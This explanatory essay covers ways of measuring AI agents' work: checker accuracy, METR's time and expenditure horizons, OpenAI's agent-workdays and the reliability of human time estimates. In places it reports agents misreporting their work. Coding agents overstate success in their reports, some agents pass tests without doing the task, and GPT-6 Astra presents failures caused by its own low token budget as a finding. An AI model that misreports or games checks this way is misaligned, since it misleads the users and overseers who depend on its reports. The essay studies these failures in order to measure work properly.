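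Those were test scenarios, but ordinary use looks similar. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the agents' logs and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of these claims are minor, so the figure is not a failure rate. In cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error, the most common problem was overstated success.

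### What tests accept and people reject

Automatic tests catch many of these failures, but people reject a lot of work that passes them. METR measured this for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

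METR also mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR rescaled every score to count 68% as 100%. After that correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average (35 without the correction), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from untidy code to breaking something else or not fixing the issue.

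The choice of verifier has a large effect on human-equivalent figures. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans about 50 minutes if tests judge success, but about 8 minutes if maintainers do. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are short. METR found a similar gap in an earlier, smaller comparison, *Research Update* (2025), in which its own staff reviewed the work.

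The study may understate what agents can do. The agents got one attempt and no reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would revise the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models tested are also old by now. The finding that passing a test suite and satisfying a maintainer are different standards should still last.

Epoch AI ran the comparison for office and research work on its own jobs. In the October round, six models received 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt and no human help. Staff then graded the output against a list of requirements. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026),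 in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round of hand grading with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, so by that standard there were no verified results, and tokens per verified result has no finite value. Epoch AI had already dropped one easy task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The group now partly automates that step.

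Acceptance rates are also rising in freelance work, from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators compare an AI's finished project, such as an animation or a web app, with a paid professional's version. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch.

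### The cost of a correct result that passes a check

The agent's report, the test suite and the human reviewer each serve as a check on the result, so one formula can cover all three. Let g be the tokens or money used to generate one attempt and v the amount used to check it, in the same unit. As before, p is the success rate. The checker accepts a correct result with probability a and a wrong one with probability b.

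Each attempt costs g + v, and a fraction p × a of the attempts ends as a correct result that the checker accepts. Therefore

cost per correct accepted result = (g + v) / (p × a)

The checker also lets some wrong results through, a fraction (1 − p) × b of all attempts, so

share of accepted results that are correct = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If p = 0.5, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts produces 500 correct results and 500 wrong ones. The checker accepts 475 of the correct results and 50 of the wrong ones, so 90.5% of the accepted results are correct. Each accepted correct result takes about 2.1(g + v) tokens. If each attempt takes 150,000 tokens and an AI checker uses another 50,000 to check it, that comes to about 421,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 under the t/p formula.

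A buyer needs to know both the tokens used per correct accepted result and the share of accepted results that are correct, because the token count alone can't distinguish a perfect checker from none at all. A checker that uses no tokens and never errs has v = 0, a = 1 and b = 0. Accepting everything without checking has v = 0, a = 1 and b = 1. Both use g/p tokens per correct result. But at p = 0.5, half the results accepted without checking are wrong, while the perfect checker accepts only correct ones.

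Results accepted by the same checker are also less likely to be correct on harder tasks, because the agent produces more wrong results that the checker can let through. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, 99% of accepted results are correct when the agent succeeds 90% of the time, 70% when it succeeds 20% of the time, and 33% when it succeeds 5% of the time.

The measurements above give rough values of a and b for real checkers:

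| Checker | Judged against | a | b | Correct share at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report, airline tasks | final database | about 1 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Agent's own report, office workflows | final state of the apps | about 1 | 0.72 to 0.91 | 52 to 58% |
| Software project's tests | maintainer's decision | about 0.94 | about 0.4 | about 70% |
| Maintainer | the project's original decision | 0.68 | not measured | unknown |

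The values of a for the agents' reports assume that an agent which succeeds almost always reports it. The row for tests is calculated from METR's sample, in which 265 of about 475 attempts passed the tests and about half of those were good enough to merge. Maintainers also looked at a few patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one. Together, these results imply that about 30% of all attempts were good, and that the tests accepted about 94% of the good ones and 40% of those a maintainer would send back. If "correct" didn't require tidy code, b would be lower.

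Adding checkers could lower b. In the 1,000-attempt example, a second AI checker that looked only at the 525 accepted results and made independent mistakes would pass 451 good ones and 5 bad ones, raising the correct share to 99% at about 500,000 tokens each. But the checkers' mistakes may not be independent. Advani had five AI models judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and the judges tended to accept any run whose closing message sounded confident. Their best score was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second judge with the same tendency would pass most of what the first one passed. Hong found that the models tested preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let a model check itself.

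Those judges are out of date, and newer ones that look up the evidence do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks an agent's report into separate claims and compares each with the log of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs errors on honest and false reports equally, about 13 points above the same model given a one-line instruction. However, the detector checks only whether a report matches the work, so it can approve an accurate report of bad work.

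### Proofs

The measure works best for computer-checked mathematics. A formal proof is written in a language that a program can read, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Here b is practically zero and v is a little computer time, so the success rate affects only the number of attempts needed. If one attempt in a thousand works, a proof takes about a thousand attempts, but the one that passes is correct. With the same success rate and b = 0.1, fewer than one accepted result in a hundred would be correct. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Nobody needs to follow the proof's steps to know that they hold.

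A program can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take the theorem to mean. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, so a person can check this quickly. Results in Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of subatomic forces, rest on long chains of definitions. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that when an OpenAI model produced a proof in this area, the company appointed physicists who affirmed the computer-checked version. Even then, a person has to read the statement only once per theorem, however many attempts the model makes. If that reading costs h, a verified proof costs (g + v)/p + h, and for a hard theorem with many failed attempts the first term will usually make up most of the total.

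Software is harder to verify than proofs but easier than work that people must judge, because tests are easy to run but agents can game them. METR picks tasks that a program can score, yet its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes several people reviewing runs in which an agent may have passed without doing the task. About 1,000 runs should take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent on repairs and setup.

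### Research and advice

No program can decide whether a research plan is sensible or a piece of advice sound. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who did not know how such experiments can go wrong would see no problem in the write-up, so the checker has to be a person with much the same skills as someone who could have done the work.

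That person's time is in minutes, but v has to be in the same unit as g. Converting 30 minutes of review to tokens requires the conversion factor k, which the measure was supposed to help estimate. At GPT-5's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, the review would be anywhere from 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. So for this kind of work, the measure has to be in money or time.

Suppose an attempt at a market analysis costs $3 in tokens, and an analyst paid $100 an hour reviews it in 30 minutes. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.95,

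cost per correct accepted result = ($3 + $50) / 0.475 = about $112

Tokens account for $6 of the cost per verified result. If the agent reasons twice as long and its success rate rises from 50% to 55%, that cost falls to $107, while tokens per result rise by 82%. Someone tracking tokens per verified result would see a marked loss of efficiency, even though the firm would be saving money.

The first case takes about 63 minutes of review per correct result. If the analyst could write the analysis alone in an hour, the agent saves no time.

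The formula assigns no value to a rejected result, which is often too low. An analyst may prefer to repair a weak draft rather than request a new one. If the review is perfect and every rejected draft takes 45 minutes to fix, the average cost is $3 + $50 + 0.5 × $75, or about $91, compared with $106 for requesting new drafts until one passes. Rejected work that meets most of the requirements, as it did at Epoch AI, can still have value, though someone has to find and fix each mistake.

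Some of the effort users put in is never logged. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged a false claim in a coding agent's report, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. That figure excludes the time users spent reading, thinking and typing.

### OpenAI's cost per successful task

In July 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, proposed a business version of the same idea. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) tells companies to pick one workflow, define what "done" means in it, and divide the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. The full cost includes employee time, human review, retries and rework. Friar also suggests sorting results into those ready to use, those that need correction and those that a person had to finish.

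OpenAI sells the models, and the argument suits a company with expensive ones, because a model with a high price per token can still have a low price per success. But the text promotes GPT-5.6 with two other figures, 54% fewer output tokens than a leading rival on one coding index and a 36% lower estimated API cost than Claude Fable 5 on a set of long software tasks. Neither figure includes people's time. The definition is fair, and in one respect it works against OpenAI, because it counts review and rework as costs of using AI.

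The harder problem is deciding what counts as a success. Friar's example of "done" for an engineering team is a code change that passes its tests, but METR's maintainers would have sent back about half of such changes. With the same agent doing the same work, a team that counted every change that passed its tests would report roughly half the cost per success of a team that counted only changes a maintainer accepted, before adding the cost of the maintainer's time.

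Buyers' standards differ even when they all use human reviewers. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. At Epoch AI, two Claude models did a data-centre analysis at a contractor's level but below the standard for employees, so one buyer could accept work that another would reject. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis lists in *All evaluations*, a document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains one significant statement that the source documents don't support. A law firm might well insist on that rule, but a marketing department might not.

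A company can avoid most of this by following one workflow over time with a fixed definition of "done", as Friar recommends. It should also occasionally send a sample of accepted and rejected results to a stricter reviewer to estimate a and b. If a reviewer gets tired and accepts more work, b rises and the cost per successful task falls. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. A national total would have to combine successes from different companies, whose results passed different checks.

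## Converting AI results into human hours

A count of verified results doesn't give a number of hours, because correcting a typo and rewriting a billing system each count as one result, though a person would need a minute for the first and weeks for the second. Analysts get a figure in hours by adding up the time a person would have needed for each result, comparing what an agent and a person would cost for the same result, or counting the hours the agent ran.

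### Adding up the time a person would need

The simplest sum is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

where n is the number of verified results and each h is the time a qualified person would need to produce that result. For the developer's crashing program, H is two hours. It stays at two hours if the agent succeeds on its first attempt with 10,000 output tokens or on its third with 60,000. Tokens are now only a cost of the work, like electricity.

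The total needs two corrections. The first is to subtract the time people spend instructing the agent, reviewing its output and repairing it, if the question is how many hours the agent saved. The market analysis that took longer to review than to write therefore counts as one hour of work done and none saved.

The other correction is for wrong results that the checker accepts, and it matters most for long tasks. Suppose a checker accepts 100 one-hour results, 99% of them correct, and ten ten-hour results, 70% of them correct. The nominal total is 200 hours, but the true total is 169. Overall, 96% of the accepted results are correct, so an analyst who applied that average would still report about 193 hours.

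### METR's time horizon

The best-known set of human times for AI tasks comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used such times to define the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. In simplified form, the curve is

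p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h / T)^β)

Here p(h) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person h hours, T is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals T, the chance is one half. With T = 2 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long the work takes people. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

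A time horizon does not measure an amount of work either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a horizon of about an hour can solve them all, even though they count for 1,000 hours in the sum above. Multiplying an agent's horizon by the number of agents running therefore gives a meaningless figure.

The horizon does give a rough idea of which results to expect from an agent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A business would want to know how long a task an agent can almost always complete, but in January 2026 METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every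 length bracket. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The measure has also not kept pace with the models, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. One of the open-ended tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier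 were clearly below it. A horizon measured on software tasks with automatic checks is therefore a poor guide to how much open-ended work an agent can finish.

### Cost at equal quality

A buyer may care less about hours than about whether the agent is cheaper than a person for the same result. A July 2026 note by METR, which compares ten measures of agent ability, includes this one:

human-relative cost = human cost of reaching a score / agent cost of reaching the same score

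The ratio divides the human cost by the AI cost, so a value of 5 means the person costs five times as much. The human cost is a wage multiplied by the same human times used in the sum of hours, so errors in those times carry over to the ratio. Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass instead uses the cheaper of the person and the AI for each problem.

The ratio of human cost to agent cost can depend heavily on the score. Suppose people speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of their time. An agent finds a 0.5% speedup for $200 and a 1% speedup for $500, but it never gets past 1%, however long it runs. The ratio is 6.25 at a 0.5% speedup and 5 at 1%. At 1.5% it is zero, because the agent can't reach that score at any cost.

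METR's expenditure horizon does not require choosing a score. It is the budget at which a person and an agent make the same progress. In this example it is $2,500, where both reach 1%. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR also defines a cost saving, the largest gap between what a person would have charged for the agent's result and what the agent cost, which is $2,000 here.

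If the agent used more tokens for the same work and all its costs doubled, the ratio at 1% would fall to 2.5 and the saving to $1,500, but the expenditure horizon would still be $2,500. The horizon shows how far the agent gets before it stops making progress, and the cost of getting there hardly affects it, so it is useful for measuring ability but poor for measuring value for money. It also has no finite value when an agent beats people at every budget. The ratio still works in that case, which is a good reason to prefer it as agents improve.

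### The NanoGPT experiment

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 with an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records.

METR first estimated the cost of a 1% speedup when people do the work. Two frequent contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI judge estimate the effort behind records since January 2025 from their code and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The judge's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

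Six agents then started from record 78, set in March 2026. Each had 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Experiments on the chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a token count would have missed most of the resources the agents used.

Many of the gains were measurement noise. Training time varies slightly from run to run, so the best of many measurements looks like an improvement even when nothing has changed. When METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

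At 16 hours per 1% speedup, Opus 4.8's result equals about 24 hours of human work and GPT-5.5's about 16. Counting only the ideas that the contest's maintainer judged good enough to merge lowers these figures to about 14 and 8 hours. Those were about 70% of the agents' ideas, but they produced only around 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected some because they were tuned too closely to the contest's exact target.

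METR also recalculated the horizons with other estimates of what people would charge:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people were 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon would be 28 times shorter and GPT-5.5 would be slightly ahead. But METR's estimate of the human cost is probably too low. METR thinks it underestimated the human effort because it left out the research that contributors borrowed from and much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas.

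Newer models do much better on this kind of problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs on a version of the contest that focuses on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record over 8.7 days of agent time. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% in 3.0 days and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% in 1.1 days, so longer runs may explain part of the difference. In November 2026, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a budget version of the speedrun. Neither source gives an expenditure horizon, but the July figures are almost certainly too low for today's best models.

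### What an hour of an agent's work costs

The expenditure horizon concerns one optimisation problem, but the philosopher Toby Ord asked a similar question about METR's whole collection of tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he used a METR chart of performance against spending to work out what agents cost per hour of human work, dividing the money a model needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. The human engineers in the chart cost at least $120 an hour.

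| Model | Task length or stage | Cost per human hour of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

Using GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and about $240 for a two-hour task, 24 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. The cost of an engineer rises in proportion to the length of the task. GPT-5 was therefore about nine times cheaper than an engineer on the shorter tasks and no cheaper on the longer ones, so no single ratio of human to agent cost applies to both.

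Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates and several times too high. This weakens the comparison between o3 and Grok 4, and the comparison with human wages. A wrong price would change all of GPT-5's costs by the same factor, so it would not affect the ninefold rise within that model. The agents also failed half the time at these horizons, so each hour of finished work would cost about twice as much, excluding the cost of checking which attempts had failed.

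All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and routine work now seems to cost much less. Putera's estimate of $7 to $30 for an office workday in spring 2026 comes to roughly $0.90 to $3.75 per human hour. But Ord's main finding was about work at the limit of a model's ability, and nobody seems to have repeated that analysis for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Counting agent runtime

OpenAI has published a measure of agent labour that doesn't depend on how long people take to do the same tasks. It adds up the time agents spent running and divides it by eight hours to get agent-workdays. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. This is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research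 Intern Is Here*. Before June, agent-workdays had totalled fewer than human workdays.

The figure rises when agents slow down. If OpenAI moved the same jobs to chips that generated tokens at half the speed, the agents would take up to twice as long and the figure could approach 6.2 agent-workdays, with no more research done. Waiting for experiments has a similar effect if that time is counted. In METR's NanoGPT tests, agents that could run experiments in parallel waited less and spent money on inference about twice as fast.

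A runtime count can also be too low, because an agent that takes 20 minutes over a task that would take a person two hours adds only 20 minutes to the total. But a failed ten-hour run adds ten hours. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so some of the agents' output depended on human work in the same period.

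Runtime does show how much researchers delegate, and it has risen sharply since June. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June, users at the 99th percentile inside the company were already running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. But expressing runtime in "workdays" is misleading because it suggests a number of extra staff.

### Ten tasks, two agents

Two hypothetical agents each finish the same ten programming tasks, and all the results pass the same automatic tests. Five of the tasks would take a person one hour each and the other five would take three hours each, so the ten represent 20 human hours, or $2,000 at $100 an hour. All the totals include failed attempts.

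Agent A writes 720,000 output tokens at 100 tokens a second, which takes two hours, and spends another hour running tests. Its output costs $50 per million tokens, or $36, and its input adds $14. Agent B writes 1.8 million output tokens at 50 a second, which takes ten hours, and spends two more hours running tests. Its output costs $5 per million tokens, or $9, and its input adds $11.

In the last column, agent A reasons longer and writes three times as many output tokens, with the same results. The software discards the extra reasoning after each step, so the input bill stays the same.

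| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A, three times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 720,000 | 1.8 million | 2.16 million |
| Output tokens per verified result | 72,000 | 180,000 | 216,000 |
| Human hours, at thinking speed | 24 | 60 | 72 |
| Human hours, at 340,000 tokens an hour | 2.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Agent runtime | 3 hours | 12 hours | 7 hours |
| Agent-workdays | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
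| Cost of all ten tasks | $50 | $20 | $122 |
| Agent cost per human hour of task | $2.50 | $1.00 | $6.10 |
| Human cost ÷ agent cost | 40 | 100 | 16 |
| Human hours of verified results | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only the last row is the same in every column. The two conversions above the runtime figures use the rates behind Epoch AI's worker estimate, and both triple when agent A reasons for longer. The conversion based on thinking speed gives 24 hours for agent A, which happens to be close to the right answer, but it is off by a factor of three for agent B.

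Agent-workdays more than double when an agent is more verbose, and by that measure agent B gets four times as much credit as agent A for the same ten results. If B ran on chips twice as fast, its runtime would drop from 12 hours to seven, and its apparent contribution would fall by over 40%.

The cost figures also change when only verbosity changes, but this change is correct because the customer pays $122 instead of $50. The ratio of human to agent cost falls accordingly. In the token rows, verbosity counts as work instead of cost.

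Neither of METR's horizons can be calculated here. Fitting the time horizon's curve requires both successes and failures, and both agents completed every task. The expenditure horizon requires a budget at which people overtake the agents, and no such budget exists. Each agent finishes all ten tasks for less than the $100 a person would charge for the first, except in the wordiest case, where the total is $122, still far below what the person would charge for all ten.

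The comparison also favors the agents because testing their results is free. If someone paid $100 an hour spends 12 minutes reviewing each result, that adds $200 to each column. The ratios drop from 40, 100 and 16 to about 8, 9 and 6, and the hours saved fall from 20 to 18. Token prices, which made agent B look two and a half times better than agent A, then make little difference.

### How good the human times are

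The last row of the table is stable because it does not depend on the agent. It is only as accurate as the 20-hour estimate, and such estimates are often poor.

How long a task takes a person depends first on who does it. METR's professionals have little background on each task, much like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR expects its times to overestimate what someone who knows the project would need. The developer who wrote a program might fix a bug in ten minutes that would take a contractor two hours. A company replacing contractors should therefore use a different figure for the same AI result than a company saving its own developers' time.

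The measured times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts, sometimes very few of them, and uses a rough estimate where no person succeeded. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 20 hours in the example were wrong by that much, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so human times are much better for measuring growth than for measuring a level, such as a number of human-equivalent workers.

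Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR reported that when it enlarged its task collection in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. In March, METR said that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Estimating how long a task would take a person from how hard it is for AI is even riskier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's success on tasks in that range is therefore weak evidence of whether they would take a person five minutes or 25.

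Most real work has no measured human time, so companies ask a model to guess it. OpenAI did this to estimate that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made a request worth more than eight hours of human work by May 2026. It calls such thresholds directional rather than exact, and METR's experiment shows why. METR's model judge put one NanoGPT record at about seven hours because the change to the code was small, but the contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting. Across the six records, the judge's total was 37% too low.

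Even the contributors' own figures leave out some of the time they spent. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, on top of the time recorded for particular ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each and more than double the average of 24 hours per record. It is not obvious whether an agent that finds the same idea has saved those hours too.

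Measuring the time people actually spend avoids these estimates. In a pilot published on 30 November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. This method requires no estimate of how long the task would take by hand, and the result does not depend on how many tokens the models used. The pilot covers only one task, though, and the 3.6 hours saved are relative to an older model. Measuring the hours saved relative to no AI would require some participants to work without it, and METR said in its July note that an accurate experiment of that kind is very difficult to run.
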